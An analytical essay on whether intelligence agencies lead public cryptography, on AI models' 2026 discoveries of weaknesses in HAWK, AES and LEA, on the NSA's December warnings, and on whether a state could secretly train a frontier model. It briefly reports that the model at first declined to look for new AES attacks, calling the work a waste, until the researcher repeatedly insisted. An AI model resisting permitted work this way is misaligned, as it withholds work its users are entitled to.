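Blaze himself had supplied the best-known case on the other side. In 1993 the American government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but still allow the government to wiretap them. Each chip used Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA, and sent a copy of the conversation's key along with the call, encrypted so that only the government could read it. The receiving chip would decrypt a call only if the field containing this copy passed a check.

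Blaze was then a young researcher at AT&T, the only company that built a full product around the system. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recounts that the NSA invited him to its headquarters, gave him sample hardware and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. He found that the check was only 16 bits long. Someone could try the 65,536 possible values until a fake field passed, then use the strong encryption without giving the government a way to decrypt the messages. The New York Times put the story on its front page in 1994.

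The government denied that it had missed the flaw. In its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued that June, the American standards agency NIST said government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that users could defeat the wiretap feature with enough trouble. It cited Blaze's estimate that a fake field would take 28 minutes to produce, too long for setting up a phone call, and noted that the flaw did not expose anybody's messages. An agency that had overlooked the problem would have good reason to say the same. Blaze also describes the system as hurriedly designed, so the 16-bit check may reflect a rushed compromise more than the limits of what the NSA knew. Either way, one outsider with borrowed hardware found the weakness within about a year of the system's announcement.

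*An Open Source Analysis of NSA Cryptologic Capabilities*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, adds two cases. After the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, public researchers came close to breaking it with a variant of differential cryptanalysis. Attacks on SHA-1, a hash function designed by the NSA, also seem to have surprised the agency. The post acknowledges that the NSA may have known about the attack on Skipjack and accepted a thin safety margin.

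The record is therefore mixed. Blaze (2008) had already concluded this in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, writing that outsiders had little evidence beyond occasional technical nuggets, which were "hardly uniform in their message".

### How the NSA lost EternalBlue

The agencies lost their leads in cryptography only when other people had the same ideas, but EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows, was stolen. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprinted Washington Post report, relies on anonymous former NSA employees, who said the agency used the exploit for more than five years. One compared the intelligence haul to "fishing with dynamite". Some officials thought the flaw so dangerous that they discussed telling Microsoft. At first, a senior supervisor had to approve each target, partly because the exploit often crashed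 the victim's computer.

The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers, who had begun leaking NSA code the year before, published EternalBlue on April 14, when many computers still lacked the fix. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that one of the leaked tools had infected more than 400,000 computers before the worst attack began. On May 12, criminals used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, which locked hundreds of thousands of computers for ransom and disrupted hospitals in Britain. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to the American military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen" (Fortune, 2017). WannaCry and NotPetya, a later attack that also used the leaked tools, caused billions of dollars in damage.

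Symantec's *Buckeye* found that an espionage group of that name had used a variant of DoublePulsar, an NSA-linked tool, in Hong Kong on March 31, 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked the original. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) connects the group to China. Symantec doesn't know how Buckeye got the tool. Its best-supported guess is that the group rebuilt it from network traffic captured during an NSA attack, since Buckeye's version differed from the leaked one and the group never used the NSA's control software.

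A secret AI model would face some of the same risks. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief with enough computers could run it without knowing how it was made. Rebuilding a model from captured traffic would be much harder, because a victim sees only the attacks the model produced.

### Whether the precedents apply to AI models

The documented leads differ a great deal in length.

| Secret knowledge | Known in secret by | Public by | Lead | Secret work disclosed |
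|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | over 6 years | 1997 |
| First practical public-key scheme | November 1973 | April 1977 | almost 3½ years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1988–1990 | 14–16 years | 1994 |
| Flame's type of MD5 collision | February 2010 or earlier | 2007 | none shown | 2012 |

The table has too few cases to establish that agencies' leads have shrunk, though a decline is plausible because few people outside government studied cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas by the 1990s universities and companies took it seriously. The cases are also not a fair sample, because more recent leads may still be secret. GCHQ's work became public 27 years after Ellis's proof, and IBM's about 20 years after the design of DES. With the same delays, a lead that began in 2010 would become public between 2030 and 2037. Agencies are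 also unlikely to announce the discoveries they missed.

Schneier's *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis*, written after the Snowden leaks, took seriously the possibility that the NSA was still ahead. It reports an official's claim that the agency had made an enormous breakthrough in breaking encryption some years earlier, and suggests that this might be new mathematics, as differential cryptanalysis had been. The official did not say what the breakthrough was, so it could equally have been faster computers or a way round the encryption. The mailing-list post on the NSA's capabilities argues that an agency's lead need not keep growing, because research yields less per dollar as it expands.

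Even if agencies still lead in some mathematics, the cryptographic cases are weak evidence about whether a state could have secretly built a frontier model, which takes vast computing power and many engineers. None of the cryptographic projects needed a conspicuous building. Ellis needed a few minutes for his proof, and three people did the main work at GCHQ. Coppersmith names ten IBM developers, including himself. Fillinger and Stevens estimate that about 560 processor cores could have produced one of Flame's collisions in three days.

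A small secret team might still have found a better way to train models. That would be much closer to the older cases, but a training method is harder to test than a cipher. Ellis could prove on paper that his idea was possible, whereas the team would have to try its method, and success on a small model may not carry over to a large one. The team would need the expensive computers or have to trust an idea it had never tested at full size.

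Intelligence agencies may also be finding it harder to keep the older kind of lead, in mathematics. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) suspects that the NSA had long known of a weakness in elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption, and argues that AI models can now rediscover any such secret. If Wang is right, a discovery like differential cryptanalysis would be unlikely to stay secret for 14 years today.

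## The 2026 encryption findings and what the NSA may already have known

The weakness Wang has in mind is one of several that AI models found in encryption during 2026. Companies published most of these findings, but the most serious ones are still secret. To judge whether the NSA found these weaknesses first, outsiders have only a few short official statements and some documents the agency released years ago.

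### Anthropic's July results

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, describes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms themselves, which affect every program that follows the design correctly. Mythos Preview had already found flaws in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use to encrypt data, but those were programmers' mistakes, which a patch can fix.

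One of the algorithms is HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's signatures if anyone built a large enough one. Nobody uses HAWK yet, but it had reached the third round of a NIST competition and had come through two years of expert review. Its security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in a lattice would help an attacker, but they did not know whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos Preview found one, and the work took about 60 hours, including checks.

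For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a practice target, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. A calculation that now takes four hours would have taken about 30,000 years. The versions meant for real use are still impractical to break, and doubling the size of the keys would restore the intended security. But larger keys would remove much of the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction.

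Anthropic's other main result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. AES-128, the version Anthropic studied, has ten rounds. Mythos Preview took an existing attack on seven rounds and made it 200 to 800 times faster, mainly by removing one of the guesses the attacker has to make.

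The improved attack is still impractical. The attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take about 1.3 million years on a machine that encrypted a billion billion messages a second. The attack also does not work on the full cipher.

Each result cost roughly $100,000 in model usage, and people contributed little of the mathematics. The researcher who worked on HAWK knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on organising the work. On AES, the model at first would not look for anything new, treating work on the most-studied cipher as a waste of effort. The researcher's main contribution was to keep telling it to try.

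Checking the results took more human effort than finding them. Anyone can confirm the HAWK attack by running it on a small key and seeing whether it recovers the secret, but the AES attack can't be run, so people had to check the argument step by step. The model took about a week to find and refine the AES attack, and two researchers at Anthropic took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They were not cryptographers, and specialists might have been quicker, but specialists are scarce and a company can produce many such claims at $100,000 each.

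Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thought the two results differed greatly in quality. He considered the HAWK attack important because it will very likely keep the scheme from becoming a standard, though it involved no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than people had. He regarded the AES result as a small step beyond work from 2013 and was not sure the speed-up would hold if somebody worked out every detail.

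Green also expected AI to make more progress against public-key cryptography than against ciphers such as AES. Designers deliberately make those ciphers messy, whereas public-key schemes need neatly structured mathematical problems. People have found only a handful of such problems, and too few researchers have studied them to rule out better attacks.

One of Anthropic's follow-up results suggests that some of the messy ciphers are less safe than others. LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed $2^{98}$ pairs of messages. Mythos Preview's attack needs fewer than $2^{30}$ messages (about a billion) and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is unaffected. But LEA has had much less scrutiny than AES, and the model improved on the published attacks on LEA by far more than it did on those on AES.

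### The lattice result in November

On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the lattice mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, the encryption and signature schemes that governments want to use instead of RSA and elliptic curves. Rumours that AI had broken encryption spread quickly. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports that a newly formed group of independent cryptographers examined the method and found that it would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Matishak and Martin report that Anthropic agreed current systems were safe, but said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

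### The December warnings

Two days later, on December 2, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which carry classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reproduces part of the press release, in which the agency says that AI companies had reported other findings that affect the security of some encryption now in use. The agency calls these findings, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" and warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

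On the same day, the NSA issued a much calmer statement with the White House cyber office (ONCD) and the civilian cyber agency CISA. In the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, the three agencies mention the same disclosures but say that the affected encryption faces no "immediate and widespread threat" from recent progress in AI.

Both descriptions can be accurate. Military secrets may have to be kept for decades, so an attack that becomes practical in five years is already a problem for the people who protect them, whereas a stolen card number will have expired by then. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, points out that the phrase "immediate and widespread" would also fit an attack that works today but that few organisations can afford. This may read too much into the phrase, because officials could have chosen it to prevent a panic.

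People with inside knowledge or experience also differed in how alarmed they sounded. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said that officials had briefed his company and that the matter was "a big deal". British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed but saw "no immediate threat". *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Rob Joyce, the former NSA hacking chief, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and described the issue as a strategic priority, not an emergency. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to switch quickly.

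On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to those standards. Soghoian points out that NIST names no algorithms and seems to mean the published lattice paper, so its confidence may have little to do with the secret findings.

Some of the urgency had ordinary causes. President Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that one of the NSA's own deadlines fell on January 1. A reminder in December would have been normal, but the reference to discoveries by AI companies was unusual. Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption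 Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

The fullest account is a joint statement of December 5, in which Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say that their researchers separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the November lattice work, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies name no algorithms, withhold their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and do not say whether they found the same weakness or different ones.

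The two companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of over several years as planned. This is better evidence of how serious the findings are than the wording of the various statements, because a hurried migration is expensive and the companies know what they found. It suggests that the problem is serious but that they expect to be able to tolerate it for some months.

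### What the NSA changed in 2015

Most of the argument about prior knowledge concerns the NSA's lists of approved algorithms. Two kinds of public-key cryptography protect most connections on today's internet: RSA and elliptic curves. Curves are popular because they offer the same strength with much shorter keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, where a scheme with $b$ bits of security takes about $2^b$ steps to break by the best known method. For a well-chosen curve of $n$ bits, the best published attack on an ordinary computer takes about

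$$2^{n/2}$$

steps. P-256, an American standard curve in use across much of the internet, therefore has 128 bits of security, and the larger P-384 has 192. By published methods, P-384 is $2^{64}$ times harder to break. RSA needs a key of 3,072 bits to reach 128 bits of security.

From 2005 the NSA promoted elliptic curves to government suppliers through a list called Suite B. In August 2015 it announced a change of course, and it soon replaced Suite B with a list now known as CNSA 1.0, which dropped P-256. RSA, which had been tolerated only as a leftover from older systems, became a supported choice again, as the encyclopaedia article *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite* records. The agency also advised suppliers that had not yet adopted elliptic curves to spend little on doing so and to prepare for post-quantum algorithms instead, because progress in quantum computing had shown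 that curves were not the long-term solution many had hoped for.

The guidance that accompanied the December 2026 warning allows operators who cannot yet install post-quantum algorithms to use the strongest older algorithms on this list, which the agency had approved.

| Algorithm | Before 2015 | 2015 list | December 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 curve | Approved | Dropped | Operators should record where they use it |
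| P-384 curve | Approved | Approved | Acceptable as a stopgap |
| RSA, 3,072 bits | Legacy use only | Approved | Acceptable as a stopgap |

The agency adds that some old systems may still need RSA with 2,048 bits. It had formally deprecated the 2015 list only the year before, according to conference slides by Stern (2026), so it was sending people back to algorithms it had been trying to retire.

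The 2015 announcement puzzled specialists at the time. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, a paper by Koblitz and Menezes, evaluates theories about "certain peculiarities in the wording and timing" of the announcement. Neal Koblitz is one of the two inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography. The blog post *A riddle wrapped in a curve* recommends the paper, half in jest, as conspiracy theorising by "some very knowledgeable cryptographers".

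### The conjecture that the NSA knew

Wang thinks the companies rediscovered an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that the NSA had known about since 2015 at the latest. In this account, the agency quietly moved its own side off those curves and left everyone else on them so that it could decrypt selected traffic, but secrecy became more dangerous than useful once AI models could find the attack too. Wang reports that Alfred Menezes, Koblitz's co-author, suspects the same.

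The conjecture holds only if the new weakness is in 256-bit curves, and no official has said that it is. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, infers this from the algorithms the NSA tells operators to look for, which include P-256 and another popular 256-bit curve but not RSA. Schneier has written that a reliable source told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographer's sense of the word. Prince, whose company received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was also affected.

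The NSA may simply have reused an existing list for the guidance. It told operators to look for anything missing from its approved suites, and *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) explains that the agency usually approves only one algorithm in each broad family. An algorithm's absence therefore does not show that it is insecure. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA never calls the flagged algorithms broken or weakened. If the agency copied its old list, that would explain the apparent match between 2015 and 2026, and the match would not be additional evidence.

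Still, the NSA chose to rely on the old list after learning of the discoveries, and Wang draws a good argument from that choice. Attacks tend to improve after they are discovered, so an agency that had heard of an attack on 256-bit curves only a few weeks earlier would have little reason to trust 384-bit ones. Wang concludes that the NSA must have studied the problem for years and knows that the attack will not extend to 384-bit curves.

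However, nobody outside the NSA and the companies knows when the agency learned of the discoveries. The companies say only that they made them "in recent months" and reported them promptly, so the NSA may have had months to study them with the discoverers' help. The agency may not be very confident in P-384 either. It accepts P-384 only where nothing better is available, and a stopgap has to be better than what it replaces but doesn't have to stay safe forever.

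Wang argues that the NSA's 2015 list was lopsided because it demanded 192 bits of security from elliptic curves but only 128 from RSA. A large quantum computer would break both, so the quantum threat the NSA cited gave it no obvious reason to bring RSA back. A secret worry about curves in particular would explain the difference.

But Suite B had two tiers, and P-256 belonged to the lower one, for information up to SECRET, alongside the 128-bit version of AES. The 2015 list kept only the strengths of the upper tier, so it dropped both P-256 and AES-128, and few people take that as a sign that the NSA had broken AES-128. This explanation fits RSA less well. To give RSA 192 bits of security, the NSA would have had to require keys of about 7,680 bits, which are slow and which many older systems cannot handle. The NSA explained that some legacy systems "will be around for much longer than we had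 planned".

The quantum threat may also explain more than Wang allows. Wang acknowledges that a quantum computer would probably need fewer resources to break elliptic curves than RSA, but objects that neither attack was remotely possible in 2015. But the NSA was planning for secrets and equipment that last for decades. In later guidance, NSA (2024), the agency told users that larger sizes of RSA or elliptic curves would not solve the problem and that both had to be replaced.

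Hybrids combine an elliptic curve with a post-quantum scheme, so an attacker has to break both. The NSA and GCHQ resisted them for years, saying that they added complexity. Wang finds this unconvincing because the added overhead is small, and suggests that the agencies saw no point in keeping a component they knew to be weak. The NSA's new guidance permits a common hybrid that contains a 256-bit curve, because it is the quickest protection to install. Valsorda thinks this makes the agencies' complexity argument more believable.

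Some invented numbers illustrate how much the 2015 list should change a reader's estimate. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 percent chance that the NSA had such an attack, and thinks the agency was twice as likely to issue the list if it had the attack as if it didn't. The chance rises to about 18 percent. Treating the loss of P-256 and the return of RSA as two independent clues of that strength would raise it to 31 percent, but both came from one decision, so this counts much of the evidence twice.

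In *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities*, Schneier (2013) took the NSA's promotion of elliptic curves as "some indication that it can break them more easily". Two years later, others took its retreat from them as a sign of the same ability. Both readings could be right if the agency promoted curves while it alone could break them, then withdrew when it feared that others might catch up. But if promotion and retreat both count as evidence, the agency could hardly have done anything that would count against the suspicion that it can break the curves.

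It has become less likely that the NSA hid a weakness in NIST's curves by choosing the numbers used to generate them. For decades nobody could explain how the designers had picked these numbers, called seeds, for P-256 and the other curves. An agency free to choose any seed could have tried enormous numbers of them until one produced a curve with a secret weakness. In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic showed that the seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator, run in 1997 and 1998 with the computer's clock as its starting point. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by rebuilding the procedure.

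One selection rule is still unexplained, but it rejected only about half of the valid seeds, so it could not by itself have picked out a rare weakness. Somebody could have started the generator many times and kept the result they preferred, but two years contain only about 63 million seconds, which would have given them far fewer options than a free choice of seed. This makes sabotage of the standard curves less plausible, but it has no bearing on whether the NSA later discovered a weakness in elliptic curves generally.

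Soghoian, who writes on privacy and security, thinks only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA knew. He notes that the agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War. The public therefore has almost no record by which to judge what those mathematicians can do.

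The documented facts are that the NSA dropped P-256 and restored RSA in 2015, citing quantum computers as the reason, that two AI companies reported mathematical weaknesses to the government in 2026, and that the agency still accepts P-384 and RSA for now. The claim that the weaknesses are in 256-bit curves is inferred from the guidance and supported by one anonymous source. The claim that the NSA already knew of them is a further inference, which no public document or named witness directly supports. The agency does not appear to have responded to this conjecture. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, it has disputed a separate report that it asked AI companies to pause research on encryption.

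### What prior knowledge would show

If Wang is right, the NSA was about eleven years ahead of everyone else on one important problem, comparable to its lead on differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s. It would have done this without a modern AI model, since the design behind today's language models dates from 2017, and for years afterwards the models could not do research mathematics. Human mathematicians would have found the weakness by 2015, perhaps with the help of large computers. The discovery would show that the agency could still make secret breakthroughs, but not that it had built anything like Mythos.

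Even if the NSA already had an attack on elliptic curves, that would not show that it could match the companies' models at hacking. Such an attack helps a spy read intercepted messages or forge signatures, but it does not help find flaws in a browser or write exploits for them. The NSA would have matched the models' results against one kind of encryption, while the models found weaknesses in several kinds and could also break into software.

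If the NSA first learned of these weaknesses from Anthropic and OpenAI, it probably had no secret model as good at mathematics as theirs, because it would surely have used one to study the encryption that protects both its targets and its own government. If the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, we could infer less about whether it had such a model.

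## Whether a state could have built a comparable model in secret

Old algorithm lists and short official statements cannot show whether an agency had its own model. But building a frontier model takes chips, electricity, money, engineers, data and perhaps feedback from users, and some of these are hard to hide. To match Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026, a state would have had to gather most of them during 2024 and 2025 without outsiders noticing.

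### The size of a training run

AI companies train a model by running a very large number of calculations on specialised chips. Researchers count these chips in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a widely used chip made by Nvidia. The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this run took about $5\times10^{26}$ calculations and finds that training runs have been growing about fivefold a year.

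Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert calculations into dollars with a simple formula:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{C}{3600\,F\,u}\times p$$

Here $C$ is the number of calculations, $F$ the chip's top speed in calculations per second (about $9.89\times10^{14}$ for an H100), $u$ the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and $p$ the hourly rent for one chip. If $u$ is 30 percent and $p$ is $2, a run the size of Grok 4's takes about 470 million chip-hours and costs about $940 million. The cost ranges from $0.6 billion with the most favourable values that Denain and Wu consider to $2.8 billion with the least favourable.

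The final training run is only a small part of the expense, because a company first has to find out what works. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final runs of released models. A follower might skip many of the experiments by reading what the leaders publish and studying their models. Two Chinese companies provide mixed evidence for this. MiniMax put 23 percent of its research computing into final runs, compared with OpenAI's 10 percent, but Z.ai put in only 12 percent. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million in about a year, far less than OpenAI, but their models weren't at the frontier.

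The cost of Mythos Preview is not public. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 across all its models.

### Money

To see whether an intelligence service could have paid for this, suppose it runs a two-year programme with 100,000 H100-equivalents of its own. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese data centre with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. That is probably more than a buyer of American chips would pay, but it includes buildings and cooling. The other figures are assumptions.

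| Item | Assumption | Cost over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and buildings | 100,000 H100-equivalents at $79,000 | $7.9 billion |
| Staff | 1,000 people at $1 million a year each, with support and security | $2.0 billion |
| Electricity | 100 megawatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.1 billion |
| Total | | about $10 billion |

That comes to $5 billion a year, close to what Anthropic reportedly spent on training in 2025. The main American intelligence budget, the National Intelligence Program, received $73.3 billion for the 2025 fiscal year, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The imagined programme would have taken about 7 percent of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives a total of $106.3 billion for 2024 when the separate military intelligence budget is included, and the programme would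 have taken just under 5 percent of that.

The United States could therefore have afforded it, and the published budget would not have revealed the spending, because the government discloses only the totals. But $5 billion is about half of what Buchanan estimated the whole NSA cost in 2017. Other work would have suffered, and the members of Congress who oversee the classified budget would probably have known why. Most allied agencies could hardly have considered spending that much.

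Matching the companies has since become much more expensive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's expense for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. At that rate, if half went on serving customers, as at OpenAI in 2025, a state would need about $20 billion a year to match the rest. That is 15 percent of the combined US intelligence request for 2027, made up of $81.9 billion in ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) and $50 billion in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. A secret programme would therefore have found it easier to keep up before April 2026 than it would now.

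### How large a data centre could stay hidden

The calculations above assume 100,000 chips because a much smaller cluster would be too slow. The table uses the same formula and assumes about one kilowatt per chip. The last column allows for growth in the largest training runs, which would have roughly tripled in size between Grok 4 and April 2026 if they grew fivefold a year. Anthropic's modest spending in 2025 suggests that Mythos Preview may have needed a smaller run than that.

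| H100-equivalents | Power | Run the size of Grok 4's | Run three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 6.4 months | 19 months |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | 20 days | 2 months |

These times cover only the final run, not failed attempts or experiments. The companies work at the scale shown in the bottom row. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, holds about a million.

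Most research on finding hidden data centres comes from people who want to police a future treaty on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews the methods and the size below which each stops working. Satellite imagery is the best method, because it needs nobody's permission and a data centre must shed its heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000, the equipment looks like what a hospital or supermarket would have, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and none of the smaller ones.

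Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think hiding one near the upper end would be difficult. They acknowledge that the lower limit depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may see more than public researchers can. A rival's intelligence service could therefore have found a secret site without disclosing it.

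Steady electricity use does not reliably identify a data centre, because cryptocurrency mines also draw power day and night. The United States has at least 137 of these mines, some using as much as 500 megawatts. A state could also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for 100,000 chips. Ordinary power lines are easy to see from above, however, and Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think it unlikely that any large data centre now runs on buried ones.

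Chip sales are harder to disguise, because so few companies make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes bought their chips through channels that inspectors could trace. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which leaves around a million chips unaccounted for. That is the most that could be hidden, and most of those chips probably belong to ordinary firms that nobody has looked up.

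The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much AI computing power China could hide under a future treaty with the United States. A reader's comment on the group's *Plan A* quotes the estimate as between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's total without the Americans getting unambiguous evidence. Applied to 20.2 million chips, that would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's view that inspectors could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The estimate assumes strict inspections, which did not exist in 2024 or 2025, so a state might have hidden more in those years.

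Neither approach rules out a hidden cluster of about 100,000, but the state would have needed it early. If the run was three times the size of Grok 4's and ended in January 2026, in time for testing, the chips had to be working by the middle of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's fleet was about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. The state would have had to secretly assemble a fleet the size of OpenAI's within about six months of OpenAI reaching 103,000, while AI companies were competing for the same chips. For a run the size of Grok 4's, the state could have waited until the summer of 2025.

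Spreading the chips over ten smaller sites makes each site harder to spot, but gives outsiders ten chances to find one. If they had a 10 percent chance of discovering each site, independently of the others, they would have a 65 percent chance of discovering at least one.

A state could avoid the problem by using part of a known data centre. Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it, 404 Media reports. According to Epoch AI, the five leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so much of it is used for other work. A hundred thousand H100-equivalents would be about a tenth of the Abilene site's computing power. Satellite images don't show who rents the chips inside a data centre, so a secret project would be much easier to hide there than in a bunker with a reactor.

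### Engineers, data and users

A programme hidden this way would still have to stop its staff from revealing it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and that standard government background checks can take months or years. The comparison with the Manhattan Project exaggerates the difficulty, because its workforce included construction workers and a model needs far fewer people. But skilled researchers in this field know each other, and former colleagues would notice if several dozen of them stopped publishing and took government jobs. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, six suggest satellites and only two suggest monitoring where researchers work.

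How long such a secret lasts depends on how reliable each person who knows it is. Suppose 1,000 people know, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it in a given year. The secret has an 82 percent chance of surviving two years. If each person's chance is 1 in 1,000, that falls to 14 percent. Intelligence agencies choose and vet their staff to keep that risk low, whereas AI researchers hired in a hurry would be less practised at secrecy.

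Data would have been the easiest input to gather. Much of the text and code that companies train on is public, and a state can copy it without attracting attention. An agency also has material that no company can get, such as its own exploits and records of its past operations.

The lack of users is a more serious difficulty. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post about secret AI development, lists the common objection that a developer may need customers to train a powerful model. OpenAI has about a billion customers, and they constantly show it where its models fail. The objection is weaker for hacking than for most skills. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or an exploit works, so the model can practise without customers. A secret model might have been awkward in conversation and still good at hacking, but its developer would have lacked what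 companies learn from programmers who use their agents all day.

### The United States and China

The United States had the money and could have obtained most of the world's chips. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that puts the US share of high-end AI computing power at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. The hardest tasks for the United States would have been starting early enough and recruiting people whom AI companies were also trying to hire.

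Taking over part of a company would have solved both problems. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a secret project using 100,000 would have taken up about 8 percent of its capacity and looked like ordinary research. But the company would then know how to build the model and would want to sell it, so the government's lead would last only until the company's next release. A secret partnership with Anthropic in particular is also unlikely, because the Pentagon blacklisted the company after a dispute and the NSA then relied on its model.

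An open national project could be much larger. Epoch AI examined one of several gigawatts and found that chip supply would limit it more than electricity would. But nobody could keep a project of that size secret.

The Chinese state can more easily direct a private laboratory, but China's laboratories were behind. According to Just Security, Chinese models have lagged by an average of about seven months since 2023. Chips are the main reason. The think tank IFP estimates that China's chip production would reach only 1 to 4 percent of America's in 2025. Horinger, the Huawei site, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 and would need about eight months for a training run the size of Grok 4's. It uses 170 megawatts, about twice as much per H100-equivalent as the American figure above, so a secret site using Chinese chips would be easier to find than one using American chips.

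Smuggled chips could have made up some of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The documented cases are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, which would buy a few hundred chips. It also describes a Singapore importer with possible Chinese ties that bought in $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. That is about 115,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 each, but C4ADS does not show that they went to China.

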